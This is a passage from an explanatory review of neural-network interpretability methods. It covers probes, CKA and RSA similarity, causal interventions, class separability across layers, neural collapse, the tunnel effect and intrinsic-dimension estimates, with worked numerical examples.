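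The clearest positive result is for the 12-tag version of part of speech, where targeted deletions did a lot of damage and random ones did little. The 7.1% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because deleting that property removed 738 of the representation's 768 directions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. With the words hidden, both kinds of deletion left accuracy at 4.7%.

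### Comparing whole arrangements

A probe needs labels and tests for one property at a time. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the whole arrangement of the same inputs in two systems. It uses one table per system, listing how similar the system's representations of each pair of inputs are. Lange and colleagues used similar tables to measure paths through image classifiers. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. The systems can have different numbers of neurons because the size of each table depends only on the number of inputs.

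The most common version in machine learning is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's average:

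CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The size ‖M‖ of a table M is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale.

Take four photographs, a layer A with one neuron and a layer B with two:

| Photograph | Layer A | Layer B |
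|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Cat outdoors | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| Dog indoors | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Dog outdoors | 1 | (1, 1) |

Here XᵀX is the single number 4. YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √32, or about 5.66. YᵀX contains a 4 for layer B's cat-dog neuron and a 0 for its indoor-outdoor neuron, so the numerator is 4² + 0², or 16. The score is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71.

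Tripling the activations of the indoor-outdoor neuron lowers the score to 0.11, even though the cat-dog neuron is unchanged and the same flat boundary still separates cats from dogs.

CKA doesn't change when either space is rotated or stretched equally in all directions, so it can't help settle whether the neurons' own axes matter. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately kept it sensitive to unequal stretching. A score unaffected by such stretching would be useless for wide layers, because it would treat all representations alike once a layer had as many neurons as there were test inputs. However, this sensitivity lets the directions in which activations vary most dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, where earlier measures failed.

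CKA can give a badly wrong impression of depth. In very deep or wide image classifiers, it finds long runs of consecutive layers that seem almost identical, which suggests that the later layers in a run do little to the image. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these runs to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the runs in all three networks examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The high scores came from a shared response to a background colour and didn't show what the layers did with most images.

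CKA can also miss large losses of information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the representations varied least. CKA showed no detectable difference until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar threshold for an image classifier, 99% on average.

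Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that the CKA score can easily be changed with little effect on what a network does. They took a classifier's last hidden layer and moved the representations of one class further from the rest without crossing any class boundary. CKA between the original and altered versions fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier could sort both with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network so that its first and last layers scored as highly similar, which lowered its accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%. With other targets, they made a network's chart of layer-by-layer similarities resemble a carrot in one case and a sword in another.

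Those manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues accept that such cases may never arise in many applications. But they also found high CKA scores without any manipulation when they compared the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and one with no training. The image filters in those layers were drastically different across the three networks.

Two networks can represent the same features and still get a low similarity score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically for networks that store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. If two networks compress the same n features into m neurons through independent random weights, and m is much smaller than n, their CKA is about m/n. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it would be around 0.1. A pair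 that shares only some features can score higher if it compresses them less. Random overlap is a worst case, and networks trained in the same way may overlap their features in similar ways.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can represent exactly the same functions and still have a low CKA score, because duplicating or rescaling features changes the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can decide the result. If ordering all pairs of inputs by distance gives the same order in two models, every input has the same nearest neighbours in both, but the models can still fail a CKA test because the distances grow at different rates.

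There is some reason to prefer comparing near neighbours to comparing large distances. In *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, Karlgren and Kanerva (2021) note that two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. They argue that in a space of word meanings, where most pairs of words are unrelated, exact comparisons among such large distances may be meaningless.

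### Why simple properties look more important

Probes, similarity scores and two-dimensional plots of a layer all tend to favour properties that account for much of the variation among its representations. Lampinen and colleagues designed an experiment in which these were not the properties that mattered most to the network's computation.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 ones and zeros to report two properties of each list. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, a larger version of XOR. The two properties were independent and equally important to the task, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. They then measured how much of the variation in the next-to-last layer they could predict from each property alone. The easy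 property predicted over 50% of it, and the hard one about 5%.

A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, split entirely by the easy property. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its answers about the hard property were no better than chance until they kept at least four. Someone who saw only the plot might therefore wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the hard property.

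The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and training it on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. The hard property can also take more forms, because a network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each method leaves a different pattern in the layer. When the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs, the gap vanished.

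Properties also took up less of the representation if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer had to report them later in its output. But some image classifiers with residual connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour first, and one common training method reversed the usual pattern under some settings.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is also biased toward easy properties. Under RSA, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property, and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the same hard property did not look especially similar to one another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have the same weakness, because training rewards them for reconstructing whatever varies most.

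The visible geometry of a layer may therefore mostly reflect the simplest properties the layer represents. A mapping account based on an orderly progression of clusters from layer to layer could leave out most of the difficult computation.

Lampinen and colleagues add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate step therefore contains the right information in a form that no simple probe could read. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks probably tend to use simpler formats. But it shows that a system can use information systematically even when every linear probe fails to detect that information.

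### Changing a representation

A causal test alters a representation partway through the network and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Because it relies on those layers rather than on a classifier trained by a researcher, it can show that the network uses information in the representation, whereas a probe shows only that the information is available.

In an ablation, the researcher removes part of a network's computation, for example by setting a neuron to zero, deleting a direction or skipping a layer, then checks what happens to the output. Amnesic probing ablates many directions at once.

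Patching copies part of a representation from one input to another. We could run the cat-and-dog network on a cat and save its fifth-layer activations, then run it on a dog and replace some of the dog's activations with the cat's. If replacing the activations along a few directions changes the answer to "cat", later layers rely on those directions to tell the animals apart. We would learn nothing from replacing the whole layer, because this network's later layers receive no other input and would have to give the cat's answer.

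Steering adds a chosen direction to a representation. Lampinen and colleagues used it to check that their hard property affected the output. For each property, they subtracted the typical representation without it from the typical one with it, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. A large enough push along the easy property's direction reversed the easy answer for every test item without changing the hard answers. Pushing along the hard property's direction reversed the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the push was extremely large. The hard answers took a smaller push to reverse, so the hard property affected the output just as strongly as the easy one, even though it barely showed in the plots.

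Causal tests can mislead as well. If an ablation has no effect, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues needed 22 rounds of deletion to stop linear probes from finding the 12 part-of-speech tags, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs it. A large effect may come from general damage, which is why the comparison with random directions matters. Steering may also produce a representation that no real input would, especially if the normal representations lie on a curved surface.

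Choosing what to change is also difficult. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually find their targets with the same tools that favour high-variance properties, so they may never test properties with lower variance. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm the effect of a second one that normally contributes, making the first look like the whole explanation.

From weakest to strongest, the different kinds of evidence support these conclusions:

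1. A high similarity score shows that the largest variations in two sets of representations line up. The layers may still do different work.
2. An accurate linear probe shows that a flat boundary can separate a property at that layer.
3. A probe that also clearly beats its control task and an untrained network shows that training made the property easier to read there.
4. An ablation that does much more harm than random deletions shows that the output depends on what the researcher removed.
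5. Patching or steering that changes the output as predicted, and leaves unrelated answers alone, shows that the altered part of the representation can control that property in the output. Other parts may control it too.

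## How classes become separable with depth in image classifiers

Training penalises only a classifier's final output, but Alain and Bengio (2016) found in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the earlier layers also make the classes easier to separate. They fitted a linear probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a residual network already trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

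| After block | Numbers the probe received | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% |
| 3 | 256 | 88% |
| 7 | 512 | 76% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The probes' error was 99% at the network's input and fell at almost every block. Later probes had the advantage of more inputs, because Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's responses over the whole image and later blocks have more filters. But this can't explain the whole trend, because error fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where every probe had 1,024 inputs. Error also didn't fall from block 7 to block 8, even though the number of inputs doubled.

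Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the photograph. The layers instead put the existing information into a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw code of an image file. The printout may contain more information, but a person in danger from the lion could not read it quickly enough to escape.

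Classes can become easier to separate with depth even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, before training, when the weights were random, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, error fell at nearly every layer.

### How many objects a layer can keep apart

A probe's score depends on which classes it is trained to distinguish. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured a more general property, manifold capacity, in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. Manifold capacity quantifies the untangling that DiCarlo and Cox described.

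A layer with N neurons represents each of P objects as a cloud of points. If a coin toss assigns each object to group A or group B, a flat boundary can almost always completely separate A's clouds from B's when there are few objects, but almost never when there are many. In a large layer this change is sharp, and the ratio P/N at which it happens is the capacity.

If every cloud has shrunk to a single point, the capacity is 2, so 1,000 neurons can sort about 2,000 objects. If each cloud extends without limit in D randomly oriented directions, the capacity is 1/(D + ½). With D = 20, 1,000 neurons can sort only about 49 objects. Real clouds have a limited extent, so capacity depends on their size as well as their number of directions.

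Cohen and colleagues define a cloud's radius and dimension using the points that determine the boundary's position. For any one grouping, each cloud contributes at most one such point, which moves as the grouping changes. The radius is how far these points spread relative to the distance between clouds, and the dimension is roughly the number of directions in which they spread.

In AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity began at the level expected for randomly grouped points and ended about ten times higher. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement. Shuffling the images among the objects eliminated the improvement, so the improvement reflects what the network learned about those objects.

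The radius shrank steadily, but the dimension rose in the intermediate layers before it fell, and most of the gain in capacity came near the end. VGG-16, a deeper network, showed a similar pattern, as did clouds that the researchers made by sliding or shearing a single photograph. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

### A constant factor per layer

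He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, report a much more regular pattern. For n training images in K classes, let x̄ be the average representation at some layer and x̄_k the average for class k, which has n_k images. They compute two tables:

SS_b = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ
SS_w = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

SS_b describes how the class averages spread around the overall average, and SS_w describes how images spread around their own class average. The measure of separation is

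D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries and SS_b⁺ is a substitute for the inverse. SS_b has no true inverse in a large layer, because K class averages vary in at most K − 1 directions. D is large when the classes are smeared out compared with the distances between them. The law is that D falls by the same factor ρ at every layer, so that after l layers

D_l = ρˡ D_0

With two classes, D depends only on each image's position along the line through the two class averages. Suppose two cats start at 0 and 8 on that line, and two dogs at 4 and 12. The class averages are 4 and 8, so SS_b is 4, SS_w is 16 and D is 4. Let ρ be 0.5, and rescale each layer so that the averages stay at 4 and 8:

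| Layer | D | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 and 8 | 4 and 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 and 6.8 | 5.2 and 10.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 6 | 6 and 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 and 5.4 | 6.6 and 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 and 5 | 7 and 9 |

Layer 3 is the first layer where a cut at 6 separates all the cats from all the dogs. Layer 4 tightens the clusters, but a cut there can't do any better because the classes are already fully separated at layer 3.

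He and Su trained plain ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The logarithm of D fell almost linearly with layer number, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

This resembles Trim's hypothesis that layers are steps of roughly equal size. However, the steps are equal only on a logarithmic scale and only by this one measure, which ignores the sideways movement that Lange and colleagues found. The law also fails under several conditions:

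- Before training, D may even rise with depth. Early in training the first layers improve fastest, and in one 20-layer network the straight line began to appear only after 100 passes through the data.
- The law did not appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values across a batch of images.
- It did not appear when He and Su froze part of the network during training. That network reached about the same training accuracy as a normal one but did worse on new images (19.7% against 23.9%).
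- In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it was less clear in the 18-layer ResNet.
- It did not hold in the language model BERT.

The near-perfect correlations are also partly due to selection. For each network, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and kept the one that fitted the law best. Most experiments used only 1,000 training images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The results show that training can produce equal steps, but not how often it does.

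Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, report that as many networks break the law as follow it, and explain when each happens. They compare a network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with one end fixed and the other pulled. Each spring represents a layer, and its stretch represents the separation that the layer adds. Friction under the blocks represents the activation function's nonlinearity. It absorbs some of the pull, so the springs nearest the pulled end, which represent the deepest layers, stretch the most. Shaking the blocks, which represents randomness in training, evens out the stretch.

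Real networks trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way. A strongly nonlinear network with little randomness in training separated the classes mostly in its last layers. More randomness, whether from a higher learning rate, smaller batches, wrong labels or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), spread the separation evenly across the layers. Even more randomness shifted it to the first layers. Accuracy on new images was highest when the separation was evenly spread. The theory treats all the inner layers as alike, so it doesn't yet cover networks that mix different kinds of layers.

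Proofs of the law cover only networks without nonlinear activation functions, and only with particular data and starting weights. They use a simpler ratio of spreads than He and Su's D, so they don't explain D, which a linear layer leaves roughly unchanged.

He and Su conclude from the law that if every layer makes an equal, small contribution, a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, so an explanation has to take all the layers together. Their argument supports the mapping account only weakly, because D is an average over all the training images. A few neurons could still determine the prediction for a particular image even if the average improves evenly across layers.

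### Neural collapse

Engineers often keep training a classifier after it has stopped making mistakes on the training images. The labels are already right, but further training makes the scores more decisive. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three families of image classifiers and seven data sets, with equal numbers of images in each class. They found four changes in the last hidden layer and the classifier that reads it:

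1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the angles are as wide as possible.
3. The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's choice of label approaches a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest average.

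The angle follows from the symmetry. Scale the C class averages to length 1. They add up to zero, because we measure them from their common centre. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero, and it consists of C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to cos θ:

0 = C + C(C − 1) cos θ, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

In a fully collapsed network, the class means are all equally far apart, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "lorry". Measured from the overall mean, two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four form the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart. The angle is about 96 degrees with ten classes and barely more than 90 with 1,000.

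Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to deliberately misleading ones improved while the collapse was under way. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) question this connection in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. A ResNet that collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on test images, so the perfect symmetry describes how a network arranges images it has already seen. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training data went with worse results on new images or new tasks.

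### Why collapse happens, and what can beat it

Much of the theory leaves out the images. In the "unconstrained features model", training can give each image any representation, subject to a penalty on large values. When the classes are equal in size and a single layer of weights follows the representations, the collapsed arrangement gives the lowest loss. This explanation of collapse assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any arrangement.

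Collapse can also begin before the last hidden layer. According to *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024), Rangamani and colleagues were the first to study this experimentally, in 2023, and saw the examples in each class cluster more tightly around the class average at intermediate layers too.

For plain networks, collapse usually isn't optimal. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) analysed a version of the model with several layers of weights. They proved that beyond two layers or two classes, lower-rank arrangements (those with fewer independent directions) achieve a lower loss than collapse. Earlier proofs that collapse was optimal had covered only linear models, two layers or two classes.

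Weight decay, the usual penalty on the squares of the weights, favors class averages that span fewer directions, because each direction the network carries forward needs some weight at every layer. Ten class averages that are all the same distance from one another need nine directions, while ten arranged around a circle need only two, and a straight line can still separate any one of them from the rest. The points on the circle are closer together, which makes the final separation harder, but the reduction in the weight penalty grows with the number of layers.

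In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extended this result to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. They proved that the number of non-negligible directions in the best solution stays below a fixed limit as depth increases. They also tried to explain why researchers see collapse so often if it isn't optimal. Training can settle in more collapsed arrangements than other ones, so it may reach a collapsed one before finding anything better.

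Residual networks and transformers appear to be different. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) includes the training data in its analysis and proves that the best solutions for these designs are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. The paper's experiments on images and text showed the same trend. A likely reason is that a residual connection passes every direction forward without using any weights, so keeping nine directions takes little more weight than keeping two. The proof concerns the best possible solutions, which training does not always reach.

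### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tunnel Effect* that large classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the extractor's output and add little accuracy.

"The Tunnel Effect" places the start of the tunnel at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 4 of 13 in a plain network, layer 7 of 19 in a VGG network and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ResNet's tunnel started at layer 29. Making the plain network deeper lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor the same size.

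This is compatible with He and Su's law. In the cats and dogs example, a linear probe would reach full accuracy at layer 3, but D would keep halving. Probe accuracy stops rising once a flat boundary separates the classes, while D also measures how tight the clusters are.

The compression can make later layers less useful for distinguishing new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. The tunnel had discarded differences that didn't matter for the original ten classes but did for the new ones.

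The tunnel layers' weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values substantially reduced accuracy. A shorter network trained from scratch without these layers did about as well as the full one. A network may therefore come to depend on layers that the task doesn't require.

All of these experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under more varied conditions, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes. They defined the tunnel by how much accuracy on new data sets dropped between the best layer and the last hidden layer. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 practically none. These proportions partly reflect the study's design, which included many conditions that favour tunnels.

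Several changes made the tunnel weaker:

- Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the share of the best layer's accuracy that survived to the end from 64% to 78%.
- Training on more classes helped a great deal, even with the same total number of images. More images per class helped much less.
- Larger images delayed the loss. In a 17-layer VGG-style network it began at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images.
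- Shallower networks kept more. An 11-layer network retained 89%, against 69% for a 17-layer one.

The 17-layer network also shows that the two parts may overlap. With 32-pixel images, accuracy on new data sets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the network's own classes reached 95% of its final accuracy only at layer 14. For five layers, the network was making its own classes more separable while losing information useful for other data sets.

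The two groups also disagree about whether the later layers are specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they replaced the first version's tunnel (its later layers) with the second version's, accuracy on the first five classes barely changed (92.0% against 92.5%). Harun and colleagues tried the same with a ResNet on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy on the first set fell from 74% to 54%, so on this harder task the later layers had learned something about particular classes.

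Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet. The two ResNet-50s had weak tunnels, and most of the others, including four vision transformers, had none. They concluded that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data, and that with enough diversity it fills the whole network.

### Newer vision models

Many recent vision models are transformers that divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some learn without class labels, so "separable" now usually means separable into classes that the model never had to predict. Results from 2025 conflict on which layers separate classes best. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), Skean and colleagues found the final layer best in the ViT and DINOv2 families, while Uselis and Oh found intermediate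 layers better in ViT, particularly when the new images differed from the training images.

Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, with 22 million to 7 billion weights, on 18 image data sets. They fitted probes at eight points inside every layer and compared the best probe with one fitted at the usual point, the residual stream after the final layer. The best probe's advantage depended on the data set. Among models with 307 million weights, it scored 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 to 8.4 points higher on Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings. These figures are upper limits because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best point.

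The evidence suggests that the final layers do worse mainly because the new data differ from the training data. When Odonnat and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 images or added noise, the best layer to probe moved earlier as the blur or noise increased. When they trained a model further on the new task, probe accuracy again rose all the way to the final layers, as it had for Alain and Bengio. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) also attributes the final layers' weakness to this mismatch. Probing elsewhere helped less in models trained on more data, although those models differed in other ways too.

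In modern networks, separability therefore rises steadily with depth for the task that the network last trained on. For other tasks, it may peak at an earlier layer and then fall. The broad pattern behind the tunnel effect also holds, but its size depends on the training data and the new task, and the split into two distinct parts does not hold in general.

How well a probe separates the classes also depends on where in a layer it is placed. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and data set, the best place was just after the activation function in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The residual stream after any layer, including the last, was best in only 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the activations usually have more dimensions than the residual stream, which gives the probe more to work with. Still, measuring accuracy at only one point per layer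 can miss large differences within the layer.

Properties other than class can become harder to read in later layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes on a 12-layer vision transformer to estimate the distance from the camera to parts of a scene. The average error was lowest at layer 8, at 0.88 metres, compared with about 1.1 metres in a network with random weights. The error had risen again by the final layer, presumably because the network's own labels didn't depend on distance.

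## How many dimensions are used and what is discarded

When a property becomes harder to read in later layers, as distance from the camera did in that vision transformer, those layers may have discarded it. We can count the dimensions each layer's representations occupy instead of probing for one property after another.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them with almost no loss, or the dimension of the manifold on which they lie. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of a list of the world's cities, each located by three coordinates. The list has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because the cities all lie on the surface of a sphere, so latitude and longitude record nearly the same information as the three coordinates. In the cat-and-dog network, photographs of one motionless cat from every direction would form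 a surface of at most two dimensions inside a 500-dimensional space.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method, finds the straight directions along which data vary most. It would find three for the cities, because it counts dimensions correctly only when the points lie on a flat surface.

### Counting dimensions from near neighbours

Many studies of networks instead use the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues published in 2017. According to *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), TwoNN uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

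The ratio depends on the dimension because of how volume grows. Suppose the points are spread evenly through a small neighbourhood of d dimensions, where the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that it lies within a fraction 1/x of that radius is therefore (1/x)^d, which gives

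P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. It follows that ln μ has an average of 1/d, so for N points the estimate is

d = N / Σ ln μ

Here it is for five invented photographs:

| Photograph | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
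| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.099 |

The last column adds up to 2.515, so d is 5/2.515, or about 2. If each point's second neighbour were 5% further away than its first, d would be about 20, and at 1% it would be about 100. High estimates therefore depend on very small differences between distances.

Noise can inflate the estimate. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional from a distance, but its fibres stick out in a third direction, and two very close points may differ mainly in that direction. Over large distances, the curvature of the manifold can distort the estimate. A common check is to discard points at random, which leaves each remaining point with more distant nearest neighbours, and see whether the estimate stays the same. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep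 neural networks* (2025) describes an alternative called Gride, which keeps all the data and compares more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd.

Dimension estimates also depend on sample size. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, note that the TwoNN estimator is roughly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but underestimates higher dimensions when data are limited, so they treat larger estimates as lower bounds.

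### A rise and then a fall in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, taking about 500 images from each of seven categories and averaging the results. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 100 and 120 by 20% to 40% of the way through the network. It then fell steadily, often to about ten at the output. In one VGG network that they retrained on computer-generated views of 40 objects, a late layer had about 100,000 neurons but an intrinsic dimension of about 19.

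They argue that 1,000 categories need at least roughly ten dimensions, since ten yes-or-no distinctions give 1,024 combinations. But this assumes that each dimension represents one such distinction. Classes arranged around a circle, as in the low-rank alternative to neural collapse, need only one intrinsic dimension.

Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer classified new images better, with a correlation of 0.94. That dimension ranged from about 12 in the 152-layer ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet. In an untrained VGG network, the dimension stayed nearly constant across layers. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking.

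The manifolds were also strongly curved. Covering 90% of the variation in VGG-16's last hidden layer took about 200 PCA directions, while TwoNN estimated the layer's intrinsic dimension at 18. This complicates DiCarlo and Cox's proposal that successive stages flatten the manifolds. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that flattening may not be necessary for making classes separable, and that reducing the dimension seems to matter more.

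To explain the initial rise, they returned to the handwritten digits, where the dimension had not risen at first. They brightened each image by a different random amount, applied equally to all its pixels. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to 3, because brightness now accounted for most of the distance between images. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension now rose across its early layers before falling. The early layers of larger classifiers may likewise be removing variation in brightness and contrast, so that other differences account for more of the distance between images.

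### The high-dimensional phase in transformers

The dimension also rises in transformers, but how it changes afterwards varies. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) covers two families of models that learn without labels. One of them, ESM-2, learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In ESM-2 models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 respectively. It then stayed between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers and climbed back towards its starting value at the end.

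The iGPT models predict an image one pixel at a time. The dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, again rising with model size. In the two larger models, it dropped to about 22 at 40% of the depth and then rose to a second, lower peak.

Valeriani and colleagues also checked how often an input's nearest neighbours shared its label, using labels the models had never seen. For proteins, the label was a superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and similar structure, and they excluded close relatives. The share was about 80% in the low-dimensional layers and about 40% in the last hidden layer. For iGPT, they used 300 image classes, and the share peaked about 40% of the way through the network, reaching 35% in the largest model. This suggests that the models first expand the data, then compress it into a form organised by content, and finally return to the details needed to predict pixels or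 amino acids.

Language models seem to reach abstract content earlier. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) tested five models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per token. They gave each model 20-token passages from books, web text and Wikipedia, and used Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last token's representations, since only the last token can reflect the whole passage. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension rose at layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, this high-dimensional phase ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the end, usually a lower one.

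Shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout, and an untrained model had no peak, so the phase depends on both training and coherent text. During this phase, probes became less accurate at identifying sentence length and which words were present, while their accuracy on grammar and plausibility approached its maximum. Simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments reached nearly their best accuracy in the same layers and kept it in later ones. Passages whose representations were close together at the peak in one model were also close together at the peak in another.

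Cheng and colleagues report that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. But the 15 data points come from five models, each measured on three collections of text, so there are only five independent cases. The correlation between the peak's height and prediction error was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09).

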